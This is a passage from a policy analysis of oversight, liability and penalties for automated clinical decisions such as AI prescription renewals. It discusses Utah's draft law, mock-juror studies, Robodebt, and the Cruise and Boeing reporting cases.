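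An easier method is to hide the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while others had to record their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer to finish.

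For a doctor treating a patient, that result is mixed, because ignoring good advice is also a mistake. But an auditor's job is to provide a second measurement that doesn't depend on the first, and it is reasonable to give up some of the benefit of the AI's advice to get one.

A disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong. The experts who originally labelled the X-rays in Fogliato and colleagues' study often disagreed with one another. According to GAO, when CMS estimates improper payments, a second reviewer must confirm any finding that the records don't support a diagnosis, and reviewers can send uncertain cases to a panel for a final decision. This protects health plans from false findings, but nobody has to check for errors that the first reviewer missed. An audit of automated decisions should also send a second reviewer a random selection of the cases in which the first reviewer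 found no error, and the panel shouldn't know which answer came from the system.

Missed errors weaken the sampling calculations. If auditors catch only half of all errors, 748 clean audits show that the past rate was below about 0.8%, not 0.4%. Adding the 0.6 percentage points for six-week-old evidence gives 1.4%, which is over the limit. The operator would need 1,497 clean audits to stay within it.

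## Who answers when nobody approved the individual action

An audit can show that a renewal was wrong, but someone still has to explain the mistake to the patient and pay for the harm. Under case-by-case approval, that is usually the doctor who signed the renewal, but under batch pre-approval nobody signs the individual renewal, and everyone involved has a reason to say someone else is responsible.

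### Five gaps in responsibility

Suppose the system renews a blood-pressure drug for a woman whose kidneys have recently begun to fail. She faints, breaks a hip and asks who is responsible.

A malpractice claim depends on whether a professional took reasonable care, but no professional looked at the patient's request. Utah fills this gap by naming a physician. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in its pilots goes out under the licence of a physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol for the AI. Under a protocol, that physician may never have heard of the patient. The office says in *Policy Work* that it aims to put responsibility where someone made the real decision, "rather than on whoever is easiest to name", but the physician on the label is the easiest person to name.

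The operator points to the approval. If the woman was an adult on a listed drug, with a blood test from the past year, the software did what the regulator allowed.

The regulator approved a category of renewals, expecting a small share to go wrong, and never considered hers. Utah also states that a pilot agreement is not an endorsement of the product, so the agreement the operator is relying on commits the state to very little.

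The developer blames the operator, often citing a contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That may be fair when a doctor makes the final decision, but if the software sends the renewal itself, the same clause assigns the decision to a doctor who never makes it.

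Legislators have proposed ways to limit this argument. A bill in the California Legislature, AB 2575, would stop a developer or operator from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician failed to override the AI. A federal discussion draft would sometimes treat an operator that substantially modifies a system as its developer, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. Many states considered AI liability bills in the first half of 2026, but none had passed one when Manatt Health published *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

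The woman may also never learn of the error, because an audit of 2% of renewals would probably miss hers. The law could at least start the time limit for a claim only when the operator tells the patient about the error, so that keeping quiet would leave the operator open to a claim for longer.

### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. It has no bill number yet, and the office is asking for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, sets out its three classes:

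| Class | What the system does | Needs a special agreement with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | No |
| Directive | Takes a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Yes |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Yes |

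Doctronic already has this kind of agreement. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported that a clinician was still authorising each Doctronic renewal in November, and the state now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance.

Meaningful review has a strict definition. A licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

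- checking a sample of outputs
- looking at an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or that someone filled in every field, and nothing more
- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving a clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand

An operator could still run a delayed audit, but it couldn't call the audit a review to avoid the rules for autonomous systems.

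The ban on overloaded reviewers could have the largest effect, because it makes a system's legal classification depend on staffing. If an operator's software drafts 20,000 renewals a day and 125 doctors check them, the doctors have three minutes for each one. If the operator cuts the team to 25, they have 36 seconds. Even though the software is unchanged, a court could decide that the review is no longer meaningful and that the operator has been running an autonomous system without an agreement. The draft rules would be easier to follow if they required operators to record the time spent on each case and to test reviewers with planted errors.

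For systems that act before a clinician reviews the output, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. Those in control would include the developer and anyone else entitled or able to deploy the system, change its settings, restrict it or switch it off. Each of them could have to pay the patient's full damages.

If the woman with the broken hip won $400,000, she could therefore collect all of it from either the developer or the clinic chain, and the companies would have to argue about their shares afterwards. This largely solves the problem of each company blaming the other. It may be hard on a small clinic that could switch the system off but had no way to see the fault, especially if the developer has gone bankrupt. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text does not rule out treating a hospital as a controller because it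 configured the system.

If a clinician acts on an output that turns out to be wrong, the court would presume that the clinician met the standard of care, provided nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut this by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

Hospitals would also have to record each AI tool's version and class, the patients it is used for, who may act on its output, who is told about a failure and who is legally responsible for it. Some of this could become harder to record under a federal rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026, because certified health record systems will no longer have to include information on how their predictive tools work and perform.

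### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, has a rival proposal, a model bill called *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). It would create a state license for companies to provide medical care through AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills to state legislators, has posted a version titled *Clinical AI Services Act*. That version is a member's draft and becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve it. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

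Cicero's argument starts from the shortage of doctors. Waiting months for care is already harming patients, and many already use consumer apps that no one has licensed or insured. A licensed company would owe patients a professional duty and carry malpractice insurance, so they would know whom to sue. Medicine accepted nurse practitioners and telemedicine through supervised practice, and Cicero wants it to accept AI the same way.

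Both proposals would make companies liable as health care providers, but they differ on most of the details:

| Question | Utah's draft | Model act |
|---|---|---|
| Is it enough that a clinician can step in? | No, if the output goes ahead by default | Yes, this is "supervised autonomous" AI |
| Whom can the patient sue as a provider? | Anyone who controls the system | The licensed company |
| Does the trial period reduce damages? | No agreement may waive malpractice liability | A cap applies to non-economic damages, such as those for pain |
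| What if the regulator is slow? | No pilot starts until the state signs | After 90 days, a company that swears it complies gets a provisional licence |

The comparison with nurse practitioners is weak on supervision. A doctor can discuss a nurse's difficult cases at the end of the day, but a doctor who can stop any of 20,000 renewals will look at very few of them, so the power to intervene helps only if something draws the doctor's attention to the renewals that should be stopped.

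The insurance might also run out. The model act gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable cover, though it says cover should reflect the number of patients. If one renewal in 10,000 causes serious harm worth $50,000, an operator with 20,000 renewals a day would cause $100,000 of harm daily and exhaust $3 million in a month. The minimum bond of $50,000 would cover one more patient.

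The evidence requirements are also weak. A company would have to keep a copy of each version of its algorithm for two years so that investigators could replay a decision. But the requirement excludes parts the company can't access, such as a large language model rented from another firm, and in many products that part makes the decision. The insurance must last a year longer than the state's time limit for malpractice claims, so a patient could still have an insured claim after the company had deleted the records that would prove it.

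The damages cap would apply only to companies in the trial period that substantially comply with the act, and it would not cover gross negligence or worse. Even so, a retired patient with a broken hip has no wages to lose, so compensation for pain may be most of her claim.

The American Medical Association favors approving a particular function of an AI system over licensing a company as a provider, as Nonalgorithmic explains. It would divide liability according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. In November, it called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite proper use, according to Bettelheim. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from such laws, but its argument is sound where a doctor could not check the information the system used.

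### How mock jurors judge a reviewer

Under Utah's draft, juries would decide what a reasonable clinician should have caught. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have tested how ordinary people make such judgements. In their first study, published in 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan, either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (the rest). Each case had five versions, which varied in whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

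Nonalgorithmic and AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, give the results for four versions of the brain bleed case:

| Version | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and readers learned that half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 130 people. At that size, chance is unlikely to explain the rise of nearly 17 points when the AI flagged the bleed, but it could easily explain the fall of six points when the AI missed it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour and 63.5% when it had not. Bernstein told Brown University that a radiologist who misses something an AI has found could be worse off in court than one who misses it without AI.

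The second study, published in March 2026, used the brain bleed case again. In both versions, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist wrongly decided there wasn't one. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants, enough to make the 22-point gap convincing.

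Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care than one. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that explanation fits the experiment poorly because the radiologist had overruled the machine.

The results of an older experiment are consistent with this. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice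 Liability*, point out that court-appointed experts decide such cases in some countries and may think differently from jurors.

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first therefore has a legal reason to agree with it, on top of the ordinary tendency to trust it. Utah's presumption would strengthen this reason because it protects clinicians who act on a wrong output but not those who reject a correct one.

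A radiologist who agreed with every flag to be safe in court would also send many healthy patients for unnecessary tests. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* considers a tool that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy patients. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, the tool will correctly flag about 18 in every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 162.

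Bernstein's second study suggests that having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, as in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, would protect them in court too. Operators should also publish the false-alarm rate, because jurors who knew it blamed the radiologist much less.

The experiments are only a rough guide to real trials because participants read a short description alone, without witnesses or other jurors to persuade them. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a double reading protects the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. This case matters more for automated renewals, where the usual danger is that the system wrongly finds no problem and the reviewer agrees.

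### Holding the organisation responsible

British regulators have put less weight on the individual reviewer. In October 2026, the UK's data regulator warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, according to *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

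Holding the organisation responsible suits finance, where a trade can take a millisecond, too little time for anyone to approve it. It also avoids blaming a junior reviewer for a system that senior managers chose. But the organisation can be held responsible in practice only if someone outside it can find its mistakes.

### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for welfare overpayments. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

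Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gave A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer she had left years before. If she couldn't, or never saw the letter, the department could demand the money. Staff had previously done much of this checking. With the work moved to the public, reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

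From 2017, some people won appeals when members of a review tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, the next person to receive the same kind of letter had to start again. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people without a legal basis. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

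The alleged debts were often several years old, and the department could have spent another month checking every letter without losing anything. It had many cases but no time pressure, so it had little excuse for acting first and correcting later.

Complaints were a poor safeguard because they corrected one person's debt at a time, even though every wrong debt had the same cause. If 5% of those affected had appealed successfully, the department would have kept the money from the other 95%. A regulator should therefore require an operator to report every successful complaint and search its records for other people with the same problem. If the rule is at fault, the operator should stop using it until the regulator has examined it.

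Ministers also approved the scheme. According to the commission, the proposal that went to cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, although departmental lawyers had advised otherwise. Ministers' approval gave the scheme political authority but did not make it lawful.

### Should approval protect the operator?

An operator that followed every condition has a reasonable argument for protection. It relied on a public decision, and it may leave the market if juries can punish it for doing what the regulator allowed. A jury also sees only the patient who was hurt, while the regulator can weigh the injuries a category of renewals causes against those it prevents. A category might, for example, cause two serious injuries a day but prevent 20 by keeping patients supplied with medicine.

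The argument against protection is that the regulator knew less than the operator. The regulator studied a category, mostly using evidence that the operator supplied, and that evidence gets older every day. A protected operator would also lose the incentive to exceed the minimum standard, and Shavell's model relies on that incentive. Protection also leaves the injured patient to bear the loss from a scheme that benefits everyone else.

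American courts have linked a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits to how closely the regulator reviewed its product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state claims over a heart catheter because the FDA had examined its safety and effectiveness in detail. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared mainly for its similarity to an older device. But even a full review does not always protect the manufacturer. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a claim over the warnings on an FDA-approved drug, partly because the manufacturer could have strengthened them itself.

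Protection can also be conditional. A US Senate bill, S. 2081, would give developers immunity from some claims if they document their products' limitations for the professionals who use them. According to Congress Docket's summary, a developer could lose this immunity by failing to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault. This gives developers a reason to disclose problems, but a documented fault can still injure someone, who would then have fewer companies to sue.

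Utah gives operators no such protection. Its agreements relax particular state rules, but patients can still sue, and companies must carry insurance or set aside their own money. This is the better starting point for a new kind of automated decision because nobody yet knows how good the regulator's judgement is.

If a regulator offers protection later, the protection should cover only the choices that the regulator examined. Suppose a patient is harmed because the software relied on a blood test that was 11 months old, and the approved limit was 12 months. The regulator considered that limit and accepted its risks, so the operator has a fair defence, unless the operator had learned that the limit was unsafe and failed to report it. If the software instead read another patient's blood test, the operator should pay, because the regulator never approved that.

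The patient with the old blood test still needs compensation, and a levy on each renewal could provide it. If one renewal in 10,000 causes $50,000 of harm, the levy would be $5. The United States already pays for some vaccine injuries from a small tax on each dose. The regulator could charge more to operators with higher audited error rates, so that operators would still gain from preventing mistakes. Patients would not have to prove who was at fault, so the fund could pay even those who learned of the error from an auditor.

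## Penalties for false declarations

An operator that falsely tells the regulator its software checks for a recent blood test can get 20,000 prescriptions renewed every day, or 7.3 million over a 12-month approval, whereas a doctor who invents one patient's blood test can get one prescription renewed. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a single self-driving car or every car of a given type, so one false test result could also put thousands of unsafe cars on the road.

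### Forms of misdeclaration

| Form | Example | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | The operator labels first prescriptions as renewals | Pharmacy records, which show no earlier prescription |
| Hidden test failures | It reports the test its system passed and leaves out the ones it failed | Computing records of every test run |
| Undeclared model change | It installs a new version and keeps the old number in its logs | A digital fingerprint of the software |
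| Omitted incident | It reports that a patient fainted, but not that the software had renewed the wrong dose | Hospital records and the sealed log |

A declaration can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing the regulator's test by luck. A developer that runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one pass, and can then truthfully report that the system passed. The regulator should therefore make developers register each test before they run it and report every result.

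A true declaration can also become false. An operator that declares version 4.2 misleads the regulator from the day it installs version 4.3, so operators should be required to correct old declarations as well as make accurate ones.

### When a fine deters

In a 1968 article on crime and punishment, the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the penalty they expect. On that view, a fine deters when

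p × F > g

where p is the probability of detection and punishment, F is the fine and g is the gain. If a false declaration is worth $2 million to an operator and p is 10%, the fine must exceed $20 million. If better audits raise p to 40%, anything over $5 million is enough.

p also depends on how often detection leads to a fine. If the regulator detects 40% of false declarations but fines the operator in only half of those cases, p is 20% and the fine has to exceed $10 million. Random audits, data from outsiders and rewards for employees who report false declarations can all raise p. Raising p is often more practical than raising F, because large fines are hard to impose and collect.

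A legal cap on fines can make deterrence impossible. If the cap is $1 million, a lie worth $2 million is profitable even if the regulator punishes every lie. Insolvency weakens fines just as it weakens damages. An operator with $3 million in assets can lose at most $3 million, so if p is 10%, even a $20 million fine deters it only from lies worth less than $300,000. The regulator could require a deposit before approval, which it could keep even if the operator went bankrupt.

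For batch approval, deterrence also depends on how the law counts offences. If an operator processes 20,000 renewals a day and earns $1 on each, a false declaration brings in $2 million over 100 days. If the law treats the declaration as a single offence, the fine is the same on day 100 as on day one. If the law counts every renewal and p, the chance of being fined, is 10%, a fine of just over $10 per renewal will deter the operator at any volume. After 100 days, however, the total fine would exceed $20 million, which the operator may be unable to pay. Many laws count days instead, which works only if the daily fine reflects the volume. For this operator, the daily fine would have to exceed $200,000.

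Becker's condition fits deliberate lies better than careless errors, because a careless operator doesn't know that its declaration is false. The penalty for carelessness has to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a $50,000 internal review would cut the chance of a serious mistake from 10% to 2%, and the regulator punishes 40% of such mistakes. The review lowers the chance of a fine by 3.2 percentage points, so the operator will pay for it only if the fine for negligence is above about $1.6 million.

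### Discounts for self-reporting

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can fine offenders less if they report themselves, without weakening deterrence. The reduced penalty should equal or fall just below the expected penalty for staying silent. If the fine is $25 million and p is 10%, hiding a false declaration has an expected cost of $2.5 million. An operator that could confess and pay $2.4 million would do slightly better by confessing, but would still lose more than the $2 million it gained by lying. The regulator saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and offenders who dislike risk benefit from facing a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

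Batch approval strengthens the case for reducing the penalty for an early confession, because the confession also stops further automated decisions under the false approval. A confession made 30 days before an audit would have found the problem prevents 600,000 such renewals.

But too large a discount rewards lying. If confessing cost only $500,000, the operator could collect its $2 million, confess and keep $1.5 million. The discount also has to end once an investigation begins, or operators would wait to confess until one began.

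US customs law deals with both problems. Officers release most goods on the strength of what importers declare, and section 1592 of Title 19 penalises false statements and omissions. The ceilings depend on the importer's fault and on whether it confessed, as eCFR's *Special Procedures for Certain Violations* sets out. For goods worth $1 million on the domestic market, on which a false statement saved $50,000 in duties, they are:

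| Fault | Maximum penalty | Maximum after a confession |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $1 million, the value of the goods | $50,000, the unpaid duties |
| Gross negligence | $200,000, four times the unpaid duties | Interest on the duties |
| Negligence | $100,000, twice the unpaid duties | Interest on the duties |

To qualify, the importer must confess before a formal investigation begins, or without knowing that one has begun, and must pay the missing duties. A fraudulent importer that confesses could therefore pay up to $100,000 in all, twice what the fraud saved. Confessing is cheaper if the chance of facing the full penalty is more than about one in ten. A careless importer that confesses pays only the duties and interest, so it has a strong reason to look for past mistakes but a weaker one to avoid making them.

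The importer must also identify the shipments, explain how and when the false statement occurred, and supply the correct information. If it doesn't have that information yet, it has 30 days to provide it. An operator that admits an undeclared model change could similarly list the affected outputs.

False safety declarations seldom deprive the government of duties, so the better model for them is the part of the customs penalty schedule that covers false statements that don't reduce duties. It caps penalties at 40% of the goods' dutiable value for gross negligence and 20% for negligence. A regulator of automated decisions could similarly base its penalties on the revenue from the outputs released under a false declaration.

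### Four penalty schedules

| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US customs law, 19 USC 1592 | False statements and omissions about imports | Value of the goods for fraud, less for negligence |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
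| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | False, misleading or withheld safety information | Five years in prison, a fine or both |

Under the AI Act, the higher of the two amounts normally applies. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, that is €20 million, which is on the edge of deterring a €2 million lie if p is 10%. Small companies face the lower amount, so a start-up with €5 million in turnover risks at most €50,000. This part of Article 99, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, covers only information supplied "in reply to a request". If a provider leaves an incident out of a report it volunteers, any penalty would have to come from another provision. An authority can narrow this gap by asking every applicant in writing about any other incidents or failed tests.

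California's SB 53 has a much narrower subject. It bars large developers of frontier models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks, or whether they follow their own published safety framework, according to the law firm ZwillGen. AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, so a lie about prescription renewals would rarely count. The penalty for false statements also applies to large developers that fail to publish required documents or follow their framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

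Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. If p is 10%, that penalty deters only lies worth less than $100,000 to the developer.

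Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company that runs self-driving vehicles, or is applying to, commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety. It also commits an offence if it withholds information that the government has required. The company has a defence if it can prove that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence". A separate offence covers anyone who destroys or alters information to keep the government from learning the truth, so an employee who deletes a log could be guilty of it. The Act adds an aggravated offence for cases in which accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

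Of the four, only these offences can lead to prison, a penalty that a company can't avoid by paying and that doesn't depend on its assets. But the official text of August 2024 marks them as not yet in force, so anyone relying on them needs to check whether ministers have since brought them into force.

### Cruise's reports of a crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet.

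The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but the internet connection was poor, and nobody described the dragging to the state or federal regulators.

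The US road safety agency, NHTSA, also required a written report, including "post-crash details", within a day. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging wrote the draft. The lawyer who had to approve it had discussed the dragging with a colleague while preparing to brief the agency. Reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" but didn't add the dragging.

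For the ten-day report, the paralegal could decide alone whether anything needed updating. He asked colleagues for news of the incident and the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal wrote that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November, at GM's urging.

By then the regulators already knew about the dragging. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October. The California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it asked for the full video on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed it a longer compilation that left out the lower front camera views, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. Officials insisted on the full 45-second video, and Cruise uploaded it that day. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses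 passenger services, had heard in a phone call only that the car stopped on impact and contacted Cruise's remote staff. It received the full video on 19 October, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

| Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
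| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

NHTSA's *Consent Order* requires Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. These duties may be more useful than the fine, because they give the agency facts it would otherwise have to ask for.

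Cruise's fines total about $2.1 million. If it had expected a 50% chance of paying them, their expected cost would have been about $1.05 million, enough to outweigh only a smaller gain from false reporting. At the time, Cruise was asking the DMV to let it expand its San Francisco fleet. It also paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist (2024), but that was compensation for her injuries, not a penalty for the false reports.

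The suspension hurt Cruise far more. Cruise stopped driving nationwide, and GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, as Fortune (2024) reported. These losses can't all be attributed to concealment, because the DMV also suspended the permits over the car's behaviour after a collision. The fault was in the software, so Cruise recalled its whole fleet of 950 cars to update it, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*.

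Cruise first offered to pay the utilities commission $75,000. An administrative law judge asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld the facts, and Cruise eventually paid that amount. Claims Journal (2024) described it as the maximum, but the commission's 2023 ruling had also cited a provision that allows up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counted as a separate offence. Under that provision, the penalty for the same 15 days could have been $1.5 million.

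The authorities also differed over intent. The utilities commission didn't have to prove intent, because its rules forbid misleading it by omission, whatever the motive. Quinn Emanuel found in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That November, Cruise admitted to a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, had pointed out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and argued that Cruise had misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. A regulator can learn a lot from a company-commissioned investigation, but it should reach its own conclusion about intent.

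Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating, including sharing privileged documents and publishing the findings. But Cruise offered to cooperate after it learned that the government was investigating, which would have been too late for the customs discount. Cruise would probably also have struggled to use the UK's due diligence defence, since it let a paralegal file a safety report without review by anyone who knew what had happened.

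### Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX

Boeing's false statements came before approval and affected a whole type of aircraft. In January 2021, the Justice Department alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. The FAA had relied on Boeing's information to decide what training 737 MAX pilots needed. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people, and the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes.

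The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December 2024. In May 2025, the department signed an agreement not to prosecute. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures, according to Fortune (2025).

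The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with much of the families' criticism. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", because the government had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive. He also objected that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor. But he concluded that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with it.

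The families appealed. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the government had not violated their right to be consulted and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court later declined to rehear the case. By then, Boeing had confessed and broken one agreement but had not been convicted in the case.

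Boeing's bill was several hundred times larger than Cruise's fines. But Cruise lost its permits 22 days after the crash, while the Boeing prosecution lasted almost five years and ended in a second negotiated agreement. In Becker's terms, F was high for Boeing, but the chance of the most serious punishment turned out to be low, even after a confession. Governments find it hard to carry out a threat against a company that airlines and the military depend on. A regulator is more credible if it can impose smaller penalties itself within days, such as halving the operator's permitted volume or doubling audits at the operator's expense.

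### Do heavy penalties discourage honest reports?

An operator that fears a $20 million fine for an inaccurate report may report as little as possible. This objection is hard to test because nobody can count unreported incidents, but we can work out when it should hold.

Suppose an honest report leads to a pause in operations that costs the operator R, and hiding the incident leads to a fine F with probability p. The operator will report if R is less than p × F. If the pause costs $500,000 and p is 10%, the fine for hiding an incident has to exceed $5 million. A higher fine makes reporting more attractive, provided it applies only to concealment. The regulator can also reduce R by shortening the pause after an honest report. If the pause cost $100,000, a fine of just over $1 million would be enough.

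The objection is much stronger when honest people make mistakes. If there is a chance e that the regulator will punish an error in an honest report as a lie, the operator will report only if

R < (p − e) × F

If e is 4%, the fine must exceed about $8.3 million instead of $5 million. If e is 10%, reporting carries the same risk of a fine as hiding, so no fine is high enough.

First reports are especially likely to contain errors. In the hours after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's staff didn't know about the dragging, so a report written then could have omitted it honestly. By the time Cruise filed its report the next afternoon, its staff knew.

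The best answer to the objection is to lower e, and three of the four laws do this in different ways. US customs law excuses clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they form part of a pattern of negligence. UK law provides the due diligence defence, and California exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement matters because sincere beliefs are easy to claim. Some Cruise employees said they thought the report to NHTSA only had to describe the collision, although the instructions asked for post-crash details.

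In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, through a system NASA runs for the FAA, can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so pilots can be candid about small mistakes but can't use a report to escape punishment for serious ones.

A regulator of automated decisions could ask operators to separate what they know from what they suspect, and let them correct honest errors within ten days without penalty. It should keep the full penalty for facts that the operator knew and left out. The operator's knowledge has to include what any responsible employee knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid the penalty by having someone who didn't know those facts write its reports.

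## Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

A sealed log proves that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but the record may have been false from the start. Suppose that, before the log goes to the custodian each night, an operator's software fills in a recent date wherever a patient's blood-test field is blank. Every renewal in a random sample will then seem to meet the conditions. Auditors could find the fraud by checking with the laboratories, but the engineer who wrote the code already knows about it.

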